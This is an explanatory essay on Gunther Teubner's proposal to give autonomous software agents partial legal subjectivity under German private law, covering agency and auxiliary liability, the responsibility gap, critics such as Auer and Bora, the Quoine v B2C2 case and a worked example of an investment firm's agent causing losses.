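# Gunther Teubner's case for giving autonomous software agents partial legal subjectivity

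## The proposal and the legal ideas it uses

In 2018 the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner proposed that the law should give some software agents a limited legal status of their own. A software agent is a program that carries out a task for someone and chooses for itself how to do it, such as one that buys and sells shares for an investor. The agent could make contracts in the name of its operator, the person or firm that uses it for their own purposes. The operator would also be liable for the agent's wrongful decisions, roughly as a shop is liable to its customers for a careless sales assistant. The agent would not become a full legal person, and it would need no money of its own because the operator would pay. Teubner's reason is that programs now make decisions that no human controls, and that victims of bad decisions may have no right to compensation from anyone.

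Teubner is professor emeritus of private law and legal sociology at Goethe University Frankfurt, and his argument draws on both fields. The long version is *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2018), a 51-page article in the *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*, a German private law journal. The journal *Ancilla Iuris* published a version of it the same year. *Digital Personhood* (2018) is a short English summary on the Oxford law faculty's blog. Teubner restated the case on 30 September 2019 in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* (2019), on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law.

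Since then Teubner has revised the theory with Anna Beckers, professor of private law and social theory at Maastricht. Their book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* came out in English in 2022, and a heavily reworked German version, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, followed in 2024. Their article *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023) summarizes the theory.

The idea of a halfway status predates all of these. In *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (2010), Bert-Jaap Koops and colleagues sketched limited personhood for software agents, combined with strict liability, as a medium-term answer. Teubner keeps limited personhood but rejects strict liability as the model.

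### Capacity, agency and liability

Legal capacity (*Rechtsfähigkeit*) is the ability to hold rights and duties. A bicycle lacks this capacity, so it cannot own anything or be sued as a person can. Lawyers distinguish legal capacity from the competence to make binding declarations. For example, a baby can own a house but cannot sell it. Under the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*), a declaration by a child under seven is invalid, and an older minor needs a parent's consent for any declaration that does more than give the minor a legal advantage.

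Under § 164 of the Code, a contract made in another person's name binds that person if the one acting has authority and the words or circumstances make clear in whose name he or she acts. When a bakery cashier sells a loaf, for example, the contract is between the customer and the bakery's owner, not the cashier. Under § 165, the person acting needs only limited competence, so a ten-year-old whose mother sends her out for bread can bind her mother. The Code thus requires less competence of people who act for others than of people who act for themselves, which is one reason agency is attractive as a model for software.

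An auxiliary (*Erfüllungsgehilfe*) is someone a debtor uses to perform a contract. Under § 278, the auxiliary's fault counts as the debtor's own. A 1911 decision summarized in *Tort Law* concerned a customer who had bought some things in a shop and then went to look at linoleum. An assistant pulled two rolls aside, and they fell on the customer and her child. She never bought the linoleum, but the shop was liable for the assistant's fault because a contract was in preparation.

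Fault liability is the ordinary rule between strangers. Under § 823 of the German Civil Code (BGB), anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health or property must pay for the damage. A cyclist who knocks down a pedestrian pays for the broken arm only if the cyclist was at fault, for example by running a red light. Strict liability applies to lawful but dangerous activities and does not depend on fault. The keeper of a car must therefore pay for a pedestrian's injuries even if the driver did everything right.

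If the linoleum had instead fallen because a shelf gave way, and the shop had inspected that shelf properly, § 278 would not help the customer. A shelf is not an auxiliary and has no fault that could count as the shop's. Much of the dispute about Teubner's proposal is about whether a program that makes its own decisions is more like the shelf or the assistant.

### Partial legal subjectivity in German law

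Teubner proposes giving software agents partial legal subjectivity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), meaning legal capacity for certain purposes only. The concept existed in German law before it was applied to machines. Under § 1 of the *German Civil Code*, a human being's legal capacity begins at completed birth. But Malte-Christian Gruber, then a colleague of Teubner's in Frankfurt, notes in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce* (2014) that an unborn child can already inherit and that tort law protects it against damage to its health. The child is therefore a legal subject before birth for those purposes, though not for most others.

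A company between its founding and its entry in the register is another standard example. The law professor Jan-Erik Schirmer, who defends a proposal close to Teubner's, describes this example in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* (2019). Such a company can buy desks and hire staff because it needs them to get started, but it has no capacity where the law requires registration.

Gruber adds two examples from German law as of 2014. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had ascribed "limited legal subjectivity" to civil-law partnerships and partial legal capacity to associations formed by the flat owners in a building. Partnerships had acted as single actors in business long before legislators and judges recognized them as such. Teubner argues similarly that people in business already treat programs as actors and that the law should follow. In 2014, though,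 Gruber found no significant role for partial legal capacity in information technology law.

Schirmer distinguishes this status from full personhood by what has to be justified. A full legal person has every right unless there is a reason to withhold it, so if robots were full persons, lawyers would have to explain why they had no worker protection or constitutional rights. A partial subject has only those rights and duties that its function justifies. Schirmer thinks today's systems function as "sophisticated servants", and proposes the status as an interim measure while nobody knows how the technology will develop.

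These precedents show that the law can grant legal capacity in part, but they give weaker support for the particular capacity Teubner wants software to have. An unborn child receives rights without doing anything, so it differs from a software agent, which would do a great deal and have hardly any rights. An unregistered company does act, but through human beings who can be careful or careless. None of these entities makes decisions without human beings, so the proposal needs a separate explanation of why a program counts as an actor.

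### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias named the problem that the status is meant to solve. He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do and explains this in the manual, and an operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

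A machine that keeps learning after it is sold breaks this chain. Its behaviour depends on what it has encountered since leaving the factory, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it. If the machine learns by trial and error, mistakes are part of how it improves, and no programmer could have removed them beforehand. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for machine actions that nobody had enough control over to take responsibility for. In law, the gap arises when a machine's decision causes harm and no human is liable because everyone involved took due care.

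One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that can change how it walks and learns that galloping saves battery power. While galloping through the flat, it runs into a small child and injures him. If the manufacturer designed and tested the robot properly and the parents followed the manual, no human is at fault. Under a rule that requires human fault, the child then gets no compensation unless a court finds the product defective.

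German law already reaches this outcome with simpler machines. Beckers and Teubner cite a Federal Court of Justice decision about a failed traffic light for the rule that nobody is liable for the mere failure of a machine if no human breached a duty. They also quote the private lawyer Gerhard Wagner, who says of digital systems that "niemand" (nobody) is liable if the firm cannot be proved to have been at fault in selecting, maintaining or supervising the system. Beckers and Teubner accept that the manufacturer can still be liable for a defective product, but say product liability leaves considerable gaps. The size of the problem depends a good deal on whether they are right.

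Teubner accepts Matthias's diagnosis but does not fully share his worry. Matthias thinks it unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not control. He also accepts that some losses have no culprit. If a remotely steered Mars vehicle drops into a hole during a sandstorm, society bears the cost. He worries that such cases are multiplying while society cannot do without the machines. Teubner wants the operator to pay despite having done nothing wrong. This is less harsh than it sounds, because private law has long made people pay for someone else's fault without being to blame themselves, as the shop in the linoleum case did for its assistant's.

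### Three risks and the status that matches each

Teubner traces the gap to three risks and proposes a different status for each. The autonomy risk is that a software agent's own decision turns out wrong. Beckers and Teubner give the example of a Hong Kong investor who sued a broker for $23 million over a trading computer called K1. The computer was supposed to gauge investors' mood from online sources and predict US stock futures. On one day in February 2018, it lost more than $20 million. For this risk, Teubner would treat the software as an actant with partial legal subjectivity. "Actant" is the sociologist Bruno Latour's word for anything, human or not, that affects a course of action. Teubner uses it for a single software agent treated as an actor.

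The association risk arises when people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. A partly invented example is based on the Panama Papers, the leaked documents that an international group of journalists searched for illegal tax practices. Software marks and sorts the documents, reporters work on the results, and they end up accusing a company that had no part in the affair. It may be impossible to tell whether the software or the reporters went wrong. Teubner would therefore treat the software as a member of a human-machine association and judge the conduct of the association as a whole.

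The network risk comes from many connected programs, where no one can identify the actor or the chain of causes. After the 2010 "flash crash" on the US capital market, the authorities pursued one trader, whose program had allegedly placed false orders to mislead other programs. Beckers and Teubner accept that this triggered the crash, but they attribute most of the damage to trading algorithms so similar that they reinforced one another. For such cases, Teubner would make each program part of a risk pool, a group that the law itself defines and holds collectively liable.

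Teubner has come to apply legal personhood more narrowly. In the Oxford summary, all three solutions depend on limited legal personhood, whether for actants, associations or pools. In 2019 Teubner wrote that personification reaches its limits with networks, and in 2023 Beckers and Teubner limited personhood for algorithms to the first situation only, in which a program assists an operator. Partial legal subjectivity for the single agent was the core of the 2019 proposal and remains after the revisions.

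### The argument in five premises

Teubner does not number the steps, but for the single software agent the argument runs as follows.

1. Software agents act. People who deal with them treat what they produce as messages and decisions, as they do with companies.
2. Some of these acts are autonomous in the legal sense: the agent decides under uncertainty, and its programmer can neither explain the decision afterwards nor predict the next one.
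3. When such a decision does harm although every human took due care, present law leaves the victim without compensation.
4. Partial legal subjectivity closes this gap, because the agent's wrongful decision then counts as a breach for which the operator is liable.
5. Nothing less closes it. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the victim goes unpaid, and strict liability deals with dangerous things, which is a different risk from wrong decisions.

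Teubner concludes that the law should grant the status. This conclusion also depends on a value judgement that these victims ought to be compensated, because societies sometimes leave victims to bear their own losses, as the Mars vehicle illustrates. Teubner bases the judgement on the principle of equal treatment. A firm that performs a contract through a human assistant is liable for the assistant's breaches under § 278, so it should not escape liability by giving the same task to a program.

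The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is a sociological claim, and premise 2 is a matter of legal definition. Premise 3 describes the law in force, so a legislature could make it false without giving software any legal status. Premise 5 is the most vulnerable, because one simpler rule that compensated the same victims would refute it. The legal scholar Marietta Auer disputed the last two premises in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), published the same day as the Verfassungsblog restatement. She argued that partial legal capacity is neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks Teubner identifies.

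## When a software agent counts as an actor

Teubner's first premise, that software agents act, predates his proposal for partial legal subjectivity by more than a decade. In *Rights of Non-humans?*, Teubner (2006) asked whether animals and computer programs could become actors in politics and law. The lecture version (2007), which he gave at the European University Institute, opens with a trial of rats.

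Teubner takes Western Europe's animal trials as evidence that the list of recognized actors changes with the way a society is organized, not with the progress of science. Courts there held more than two hundred well-recorded animal trials between the ninth and the nineteenth century. In 1522, for example, the church court at Autun charged the rats of the diocese with eating the barley crop. Their appointed lawyer, Barthelemy Chassenee, argued procedure so well that the judges could not settle how long the rats should have to appear and adjourned indefinitely, so the rats won by default. Likewise, at the start of the twentieth century, corporations were legal persons but labour unions were not, although unions were powerful in politics.

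Teubner explains personification as a response to uncertainty. Someone who cannot see how a thing works may stop asking what causes its behaviour and start treating it as a partner who will respond. A person playing chess against the computer Deep Blue knows nothing useful about its circuits, but can make a move, watch the reply and adjust. The player is still uncertain, but in the familiar way people are uncertain about an opponent. Each side's choice depends on the other's, a relation that systems theory, Teubner's school of sociology, calls double contingency.

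Teubner builds on two sociologists and disagrees with both. Niklas Luhmann, the main figure in systems theory, accepted organizations and states as actors but went no further, because he thought computers manipulate symbols without forming meaning. Teubner sees no compelling reason for this limit. Latour requires much less of an actant. It need only resist, meaning that existing knowledge cannot settle what it will do. Teubner adopts this weaker requirement but doubts that it suits every natural object. He thinks people can interact successfully only with a narrower group, "adaptable software agents and domesticated animals".

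He also rejects Latour's idea of a single collective that admits new members. In Teubner's view, the economy, politics, law and religion each set their own criteria for who counts as an actor. A program might count as one in a market and perhaps in court, but not in politics or religion. The law can therefore give software a status for contracts and liability, as he later proposes, without judging its moral standing.

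In the lecture, Teubner contrasts animal rights, which protect animals against society, with legal status for electronic agents, which creates "aggressive new action centers" from which society needs protection. Under the 2018 proposal, too, the status is not meant to benefit the software.

### From corporations to software

Teubner, following Luhmann, describes a company as a chain of messages rather than a group of human beings. A bank can replace every employee and shareholder over fifty years and still owe the money it borrowed at the start. Two things make the chain an actor. First, some of the messages, such as minutes and annual reports, are about the bank itself, and together they form a self-description. Second, people attribute particular events to the bank as it describes itself, so a manager's signature on a loan is the bank's act rather than the manager's.

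Teubner then applies the same reasoning to software. He argues that a software agent is a flow of information, not the machine it runs on, and the *Ancilla Iuris* version adds that the flow is "mathematically formalized". Under certain conditions people give this flow an identity and ascribe acts to it, as they do with the bank. Teubner calls the two cases wholly parallel, but he names a self-description only for the corporation. He does address another difference, which is that humans write the bank's messages and nobody doubts that humans can communicate.

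So the argument must also show that exchanges with software are communication. Luhmann defined communication as a unity of information, utterance and understanding. Suppose a traveller asks an airline's software booking agent about flights on Friday morning, and it replies that one seat is left at €140. The reply contains information, since the flight could have been full. The traveller takes it as an utterance addressed to her, and she shows that she understands it by booking the seat or asking about Saturday. A thermometer also supplies information, but nobody treats its reading as a message from the thermometer.

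For Teubner, whether a software agent counts as an actor does not depend on what goes on inside the program. He admits that the exchange between people and software is lopsided, and in the lecture he compares it to prayer, where people communicate with God whatever God's reality may be. The assumption that the other side can communicate may be a fiction, but he thinks this does not matter as long as the other side's contributions keep the exchange going.

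Teubner concludes that a program becomes an actor through its social dealings, above all the economic transactions it takes part in, and not through intelligence, mind, soul or empathy. Beckers and Teubner later put this more carefully, saying that algorithms as technical artefacts lack the properties of actors, and that whether they become actors depends on how people use them. They place "socio-digital institutions" between the technology and the law. Their 2023 article defines these as settled expectations about how algorithms behave in a given social setting. On this view, the same language model could be an actor when it negotiates purchases for a firm and a mere tool when it corrects the firm's spelling.

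This is a claim about how people behave, and Teubner supports it mainly with sociological theory. The claim is plausible for booking and buying, where customers already deal with software as they would with staff, but it is less clear that they ascribe the act to the software. For example, a traveller whose booking goes wrong will probably complain about the airline.

### Decision under uncertainty

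For legal purposes, Teubner requires more than communication for a software agent to count as an actor. Other disciplines have proposed many thresholds, including rational action, learning, self-awareness and even a digital conscience. Teubner thinks the law must set its own threshold, and he sets it low because the purpose is to compensate for harm. He objects, for instance, to a rule under which liability would begin only once programs corrected themselves and programmers no longer corrected them.

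His criterion is decision under uncertainty. A software agent acts autonomously in the legal sense if it meets three conditions:

1. Its programming requires it to decide between alternatives.
2. It has to make that decision by optimizing several criteria.
3. A programmer can neither explain its behaviour afterwards nor predict it, and can only correct it after the event.

The 2018 Oxford summary was worded differently, requiring agents to go beyond stimulus and response, pursue their own goals and make unpredictable decisions. The 2019 conditions do not mention agents having their own goals. This is an improvement, because the proposal is about agents that work purely for their operators. Beckers and Teubner kept decision-making under uncertainty as their criterion in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*.

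Auer paraphrases the third condition as requiring decisions that are unpredictable beforehand and not correctable afterwards, whereas Teubner allows for correction afterwards, provided it comes too late to help the first victim. A test that required software to be uncorrectable would exclude nearly every agent in use, because developers often correct language models by retraining them or changing their instructions.

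The test fits awkwardly with the argument that leads up to it. Teubner says that inner qualities are irrelevant and that social practice determines what counts as an actor, but all three conditions concern how the program works and what its programmer knows about it, which no customer could check. The argument and the test are compatible if social practice determines whether something is an actor and the conditions determine which actors should matter to the law. The conditions then need their own justification, and Teubner's is that whoever opens up a choice under uncertainty and delegates it to a machine creates a problem of responsibility.

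### Three programs

A vending machine does not count as an actor. It releases the chocolate bar that matches the button without weighing alternatives, and if it releases the wrong bar, a mechanic can find out why.

A trading program with fixed rules usually fails too. Suppose it sells a share whenever the price falls five per cent below what the investor paid. Nobody can predict whether it will sell tomorrow, but only because nobody knows tomorrow's price. Given the price, the programmer knows what the program will do. A more elaborate program might rank shares by a formula that combines price, fees and trading volume. It would meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because the programmer could redo the calculation. Whether a program qualifies therefore depends mostly on the third condition.

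The Hong Kong case of the trading computer K1 is hard to classify because the answer depends on who set the price at which it sold. Beckers and Teubner attribute the loss to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price reaches a set level. If a human fixed that level in advance, the sale was mechanical, even if K1's way of reading investors' moods was opaque. If K1 chose the level, the sale followed from its own decision. A single program can make decisions of both kinds, so the test has to be applied to the decision that caused the harm.

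A language-model agent of 2026 easily meets these conditions. When told to restock a firm's printer paper, it compares suppliers, weighs price against delivery time and reliability, and places an order. Its developers cannot trace that choice through billions of numerical parameters to a reason. They may know that it picks the cheapest supplier nine times in ten. The third condition must therefore be about individual decisions, because almost nothing would meet it if statistical forecasts counted as prediction.

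In 2018, only a fairly special class of programs passed the test. Now nearly every product sold as an AI agent passes, and Beckers and Teubner already counted ChatGPT among the "autonomous quasi-subjects" in 2024. The test still separates agents from ordinary software, such as payroll systems and lift controls, and an agent's open choices from the fixed steps around them. But it no longer helps to distinguish one agent from another. A shopping assistant and an agent that manages a hospital's drug supply both pass, so the test provides no basis for treating them differently.

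Teubner can accept this because he deliberately set a low threshold. He draws the distinctions he needs from whether the agent worked alone, with people or in a network, and from whether its decision was wrongful. But if almost every agent qualifies, a legislature could cover the same agents with a rule that simply named AI systems, without asking whether any of them is an actor.

The third condition depends on what programmers understand, so better methods for explaining a model's decisions could turn an autonomous agent back into a tool even though its behavior had not changed. The operator would then escape liability for the agent's wrongful decisions, unless the better understanding also meant that some human should have prevented them.

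### Auer's objections

Auer argues that even if software agents communicate and form genuine social systems with their users, the law need not grant them legal capacity. She points out that product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form, and that being liable does not give the manufacturer legal capacity. If every social system needed a legal subject, so would ecosystems and communities of plants and animals. She adds that, if she had to choose, she would rather give legal capacity to forests, ponds and mudflats.

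In the lecture, Teubner limits communicative answers to adaptable software and domesticated animals, which excludes ecosystems such as mudflats. He does think trees have standing, but through associations with the people who act for them. Nobody proposes letting sheepdogs sign contracts, yet they still meet his condition because they respond very well to shepherds.

Auer is right on the main point, and Teubner's own theory implies it. If each social system sets its own criteria for actors, the law need not follow the market in treating a program as an actor. Pagallo (2018) makes a related complaint in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*, that scholars and policy makers often confuse the legal agenthood of artificial agents with legal personhood. The first premise can at most make software a candidate for legal status. Whether the law should grant that status depends on the responsibility gap and on what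 else could close it.

Auer's second objection is that decision under uncertainty merely describes a technical risk of the kind also found in construction planning and road traffic. This is a fair description of the third condition alone, since a brake can also fail in a way that nobody predicted or can explain. But the first two conditions exclude the brake, because it does not choose between stopping and not stopping, so there is no choice to compare with a careful driver's. When an agent picks a supplier or accuses a company of fraud, a court can compare its choice with the one a careful person would have made. Whether this difference justifies a new legal status is a question about liability rules that the concept of a decision cannot settle.

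Her third objection concerns the word "autonomy". In private law, it means the ability to shape one's own affairs responsibly by legal means, for instance by making binding contracts. She calls autonomy a principle of legal design, not a risk. By her definition, only human beings make autonomous decisions, and making software more intelligent never makes it legally responsible.

Software has no affairs of its own to shape, so it lacks autonomy in this sense, but Teubner's case does not require it. Beckers and Teubner describe present-day agents as digital assistants that decide in the interest of others, so the agents are better compared to people who act for someone else, for whom the Civil Code sets lower requirements. The comparison is limited because the law lowers its requirements for people it already recognizes as persons. The ten-year-old who buys bread for her mother has a life of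 her own and will one day make her own contracts. If Teubner dropped the word "autonomy" and spoke only of decisions under uncertainty, he would lose little except the suggestion that legal capacity follows naturally from autonomy, a suggestion Auer attacks.

### Acting without responsibility

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn accepts more of the premise than Auer does. In a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, she treats autonomous machines as morally relevant agents in a restricted sense. People can delegate decisions to them, but the machines cannot take responsibility for those decisions because they lack free will, causality, intention and knowledge. She accepts that this can leave a responsibility gap.

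Her view is a serious problem for anyone who wants software to be held responsible for its own wrongs, as supporters of electronic persons do. It is much less of a problem for Teubner, who would have the operator pay for the agent's wrongful decisions. He still needs a way to call a decision wrongful without finding intention or knowledge behind it. A court can do that by judging conduct against an external standard, such as what a competent investment adviser would have recommended. It would then be finding that the decision fell short of that standard, without blaming the program.

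### Software as a final address

Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, supports the premise from the sociology of law. He finds Teubner's partial legal subjectivity extremely plausible, and the move from assumptions about human nature to chains of messages almost compelling. He draws on the sociologist Florian Muhle, who holds that only communication creates persons, through the process of determining who a message should be attributed to. Bora and Teubner both work within systems theory, so Bora's agreement shows that the argument is sound by that theory's standards, but it will not persuade a reader who rejects the theory.

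Bora adds a mechanism from linguistics. Words such as "I" and "you", which linguists call shifters, change their reference whenever the speaker changes. When a traveller writes "Can you find me a seat?" and the program replies "I have found one", the "I" marks a new speaker. Bora is interested in whether software can take its turn in this way, not in whether it has a will. The exchange itself creates authorship, so engineers do not create it by building humanlike machines. This gives the first premise an observable basis but also makes it very easy to satisfy. Even a simple scripted chatbot can write "I", so the autonomy test is still needed to exclude such programs.

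Teubner treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Bora suspects that this hides problems of measurement and would prefer to speak of different modes of autonomy. His objection resembles Auer's complaint about thresholds, although Bora supports Teubner. He also has doubts about the word "action", at least for networks of programs, because it implies an actor to whom the action belongs, and a network may not have one.

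Bora therefore proposes to amend Teubner's closing sentence so that it gives algorithms legal subjectivity as final addresses of communication, rather than recognizing them as actors capable of action. A final address is the point at which people stop asking who was behind a message. Bora compares it to the vanishing point in a perspective drawing, which the artist constructs to show depth on flat paper. The law constructs final addresses to cut off endless chains of causes and excuses.

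With the amendment, Teubner does not have to settle whether software really acts. The amendment works well for contracts, where a court has to know whose declaration it is interpreting, but less well for compensation. Bora describes the address as the place where liability risks collect, but Teubner's agent has no money. A victim who claimed only against the software would get nothing, so the operator has to be the final address for damages.

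## Contracts, breaches and harm to outsiders

Teubner wants software agents to have limited legal status for three purposes. They could make contracts for the operator, perform the operator's contracts (and so breach them), and commit wrongs against outsiders, for which the operator would pay. Beckers and Teubner insist on the same status for all three and criticize other writers for giving a program one status when it makes a contract and another when it causes damage.

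An invented example shows what each use would change. A small investment firm in Frankfurt lets a software agent manage its clients' savings. The firm is careful. It chose a well-tested product, installs every update and has an employee review a sample of the agent's decisions each week. It has also programmed two fixed limits. The agent may spend at most €25,000 on any one service for the firm, and it may put at most 10 per cent of a client's money into any one company. The agent keeps to both limits, but three things still go wrong:

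- **The subscription.** The agent orders a year's access to a property-market database for €18,000. Nobody at the firm expected this.
- **The bonds.** A client has given the firm €200,000 to invest cautiously, because she wants to buy a flat next year. The agent buys bonds from five property developers for €20,000 each. The property market turns, the bonds lose 40 per cent of their value, and she loses €40,000.
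- **The newsletter.** The agent tells the firm's clients that a local engineering company is insolvent, having confused it with a company of a similar name. A reader cancels an order, and the engineering company loses €15,000 in profit.

Assume that all three decisions pass Teubner's autonomy test, so that no programmer could have predicted them or can explain them now.

### The €18,000 subscription

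The prevailing view in German law is that the agent is a tool and the firm itself placed the order, so the firm owes the database company €18,000. Under Teubner's rule, the agent made its own declaration in the firm's name, and the firm still owes the same amount.

Teubner calls it an untenable fiction to say that a human made a declaration when the human had largely lost control of what the software did. Some defenders of the prevailing view argue that free will and human dignity make any legal status for software unconstitutional. Teubner replies that if the constitution forbids delegating such decisions to software, the law should ban the practice rather than allow it and pretend that no delegation took place.

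The main objection to Teubner's own account is that software has no awareness of making a binding declaration (*Erklärungsbewusstsein*). In the standard textbook example, a visitor to a wine auction waves to a friend, unaware that the auctioneer will take the wave for a bid. Teubner points out that the Federal Court of Justice now judges such cases objectively, by asking whether others may understand the conduct as a binding declaration and whether the person could have recognized this with due care. Teubner thinks programmers can build knowledge of such social norms into software. A purchasing agent can learn the difference between asking for a price and placing an order.

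Auer disagrees. The rules on representatives apply to someone who makes their own declaration, and she thinks Teubner invents the missing awareness because his analogy depends on it. She compares this to Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. She adds that an objective test does not show that people take a program's output as the program's own declaration. Auer's argument is stronger, because the database company, like the traveller who complains to the airline, probably thinks it is dealing with the firm.

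Who made the declaration matters more when the result depends on what someone knew. Suppose the database company had meant to charge €180,000 and left out a zero. In some legal systems, the company could escape the contract if the buyer knew of the mistake, but nobody at the investment firm knew about the order.

The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had largely written. Boonen had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price from. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine led B2C2's program to sell ether at about that price in 13 trades. The buyers paid roughly 250 times the market rate, which was around 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades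 the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The court held that the two sides' programs had formed valid contracts, although no human on either side knew of the contracts or their terms beforehand. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he had written the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such an offer, and whether he meant to profit from that. The court would also have considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a majority of four judges upheld the finding that Quoine was liable for reversing the trades.

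The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. Looking to the programmer's knowledge makes sense for such a program, because Boonen himself chose the price of 10 bitcoin. It makes much less sense for the subscription, which no programmer chose. Under Teubner's model, a court could instead apply § 166 of the German Civil Code, which generally looks to the representative's knowledge, and ask whether the information available to the agent showed that the price was a mistake. This is a real but small advantage, since a court could also treat the firm as knowing whatever its software had processed.

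Agency law could even leave the supplier worse off. Suppose the agent had exceeded its limit and spent €30,000. A representative who exceeds his or her authority does not bind the principal unless the principal approves. Without that approval, the representative is personally liable, but software has no money to pay with. German courts do protect people who rely on an appearance of authority that the principal carelessly allowed, but this firm was careful. If the law treats the agent as a mere tool, the agent has no separate authority to exceed, and the supplier has a better chance of being paid.

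### The client's €40,000

The agent's status makes a bigger difference to the client. If the agent is a tool, she must claim that the firm itself broke its duty. The firm then shows that it chose, updated and monitored the software properly. On Teubner's reading of the prevailing view, that frees the firm from liability, and the client bears the €40,000 loss. If the agent is an auxiliary under § 278, its failure to invest cautiously counts as the firm's own, and the firm pays.

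Teubner argues for the second result on grounds of equal treatment. If an employee had carelessly bought the same bonds, the firm would have owed the client €40,000, however well it had trained and supervised that employee. The client was promised the same service in both cases. If the firm could avoid liability by replacing the employee with software, it would gain a legal advantage from a change that does not benefit the client. Teubner expects the gap to widen as firms delegate more of their contractual work to software they cannot predict.

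This is the strongest part of his case, but the gap may be smaller than he suggests. A court could decide that a firm which promises cautious investment must check every portfolio, not just a weekly sample. Auer expects the law to move in roughly this direction. She thinks duties of care in programming and using software will become more objective as the software grows more complex, and that courts will allocate the burden of proof according to whose sphere the risk came from.

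### Does this liability require legal capacity?

Teubner says that an auxiliary must have legal capacity, and Beckers and Teubner call this capacity "mandatory" for the operator to be liable. They reason that agency law and liability for auxiliaries both require a person who acted, as García-Micó explains in *Book Review* (2023). Beckers and Teubner think courts could grant this capacity themselves, as they have for some associations of people.

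The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, set up by the European Commission, accepted the equal-treatment argument without drawing this conclusion. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), it recommended that an operator who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable as if for a human helper. In one of its examples, a surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction, even though the hospital took every possible precaution. The group would hold the hospital liable. It also concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability.

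The group's reasons for rejecting legal personality mostly don't apply to Teubner's proposal, because under it the operator pays damages. The group argued that software with legal personality would need its own assets to pay them. If a self-driving car were liable for its own accidents, someone would have to give it money or insure it. If the money ran out, victims would pursue the people behind the car, and if there was always enough, the car's personality would be a formality.

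Even so, the group's recommendation shows that the liability does not depend on the status. A legislature could make operators liable for their software's decisions as they are for their employees' decisions, and the client would get her €40,000. A court could perhaps do the same by applying § 278 by analogy, although that section refers to persons.

Beckers and Teubner could reply that such a rule in effect grants legal capacity, by which they mean only the capacity "to fulfil the contractual obligations of the principal and to breach them". They are right by that definition, but the capacity is then just a label for the rule, so it cannot also be a reason for adopting the rule.

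### The engineering company's €15,000

The engineering company has no contract with the investment firm, so it cannot rely on § 278. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the company must show that someone at the firm was careless, but on the facts nobody was.

Beckers and Teubner would make the firm liable under five conditions:

1. A person or organization delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires autonomous decisions.
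3. The algorithm acts wrongfully in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain.
4. Its act breaches a duty of care in contract or tort.
5. The victim can prove that the act caused the damage.

Compensation would cover purely financial loss where contract or tort law allows it. This matters to the engineering company, which has lost profit but suffered no injury or property damage. Teubner notes that strict liability usually excludes such losses.

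The equal-treatment argument is weaker here than in contract. Under § 831 of the Civil Code, an employer must pay for damage that an employee unlawfully causes to an outsider in the course of the work, unless the employer selected and supervised the employee with due care. If a human had written the newsletter, the careful firm might therefore owe nothing. The five conditions include no such defence, so a firm would be more heavily liable for its software than for its staff. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would avoid this mismatch by tying the operator's liability to whatever rule national law already applies to human helpers. In Germany, that would probably exempt the careful firm.

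A careless human author, however, would owe the engineering company damages personally, even if the employer did not. Replacing the author with software removes someone the company could have sued. That is a good reason to give victims something in exchange, but doing so goes beyond treating operators and employers equally.

### The reasonable algorithm

The claims about the bonds and the newsletter both require a court to find that the agent's decision was wrongful. Courts judge people by what a reasonable person would have done, and Chagal-Feferkorn, in *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), proposed a similar standard for software. She worried that the law could treat the same car accident or misdiagnosis differently depending on whether a human or an algorithm caused it. Beckers and Teubner use the term "reasonable algorithm" in their discussion of tort.

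By this standard, both decisions were wrongful. A competent adviser would have seen that bonds from five property developers are likely to fall together, so buying them was not cautious. A careful author would have checked the engineering company's entry in the commercial register. Teubner notes, however, that when someone harms a business or a person's reputation, German courts may have to weigh both sides' interests before calling the act unlawful. If the engineering company really had been close to insolvency, the clients' interest in a warning would have counted in the agent's favour.

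The requirement of wrongfulness also limits what the operator owes. If the agent had spread the client's money sensibly and the whole market had fallen, she would have no claim.

It is less clear whether courts should compare software with people or with other software. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies discussed this without reaching a final conclusion. It leaned towards using the human standard until machines outperform people, and then comparing the software with similar technology that the operator could be expected to use. If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, its performance is clearly inadequate. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the group would ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot.

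That last question is about the hospital's own care, which ordinary fault liability already covers. As machines improve, liability modelled on human helpers might therefore add less to fault liability. It could still cover a single lapse, such as a cut much longer than that type of robot normally makes.

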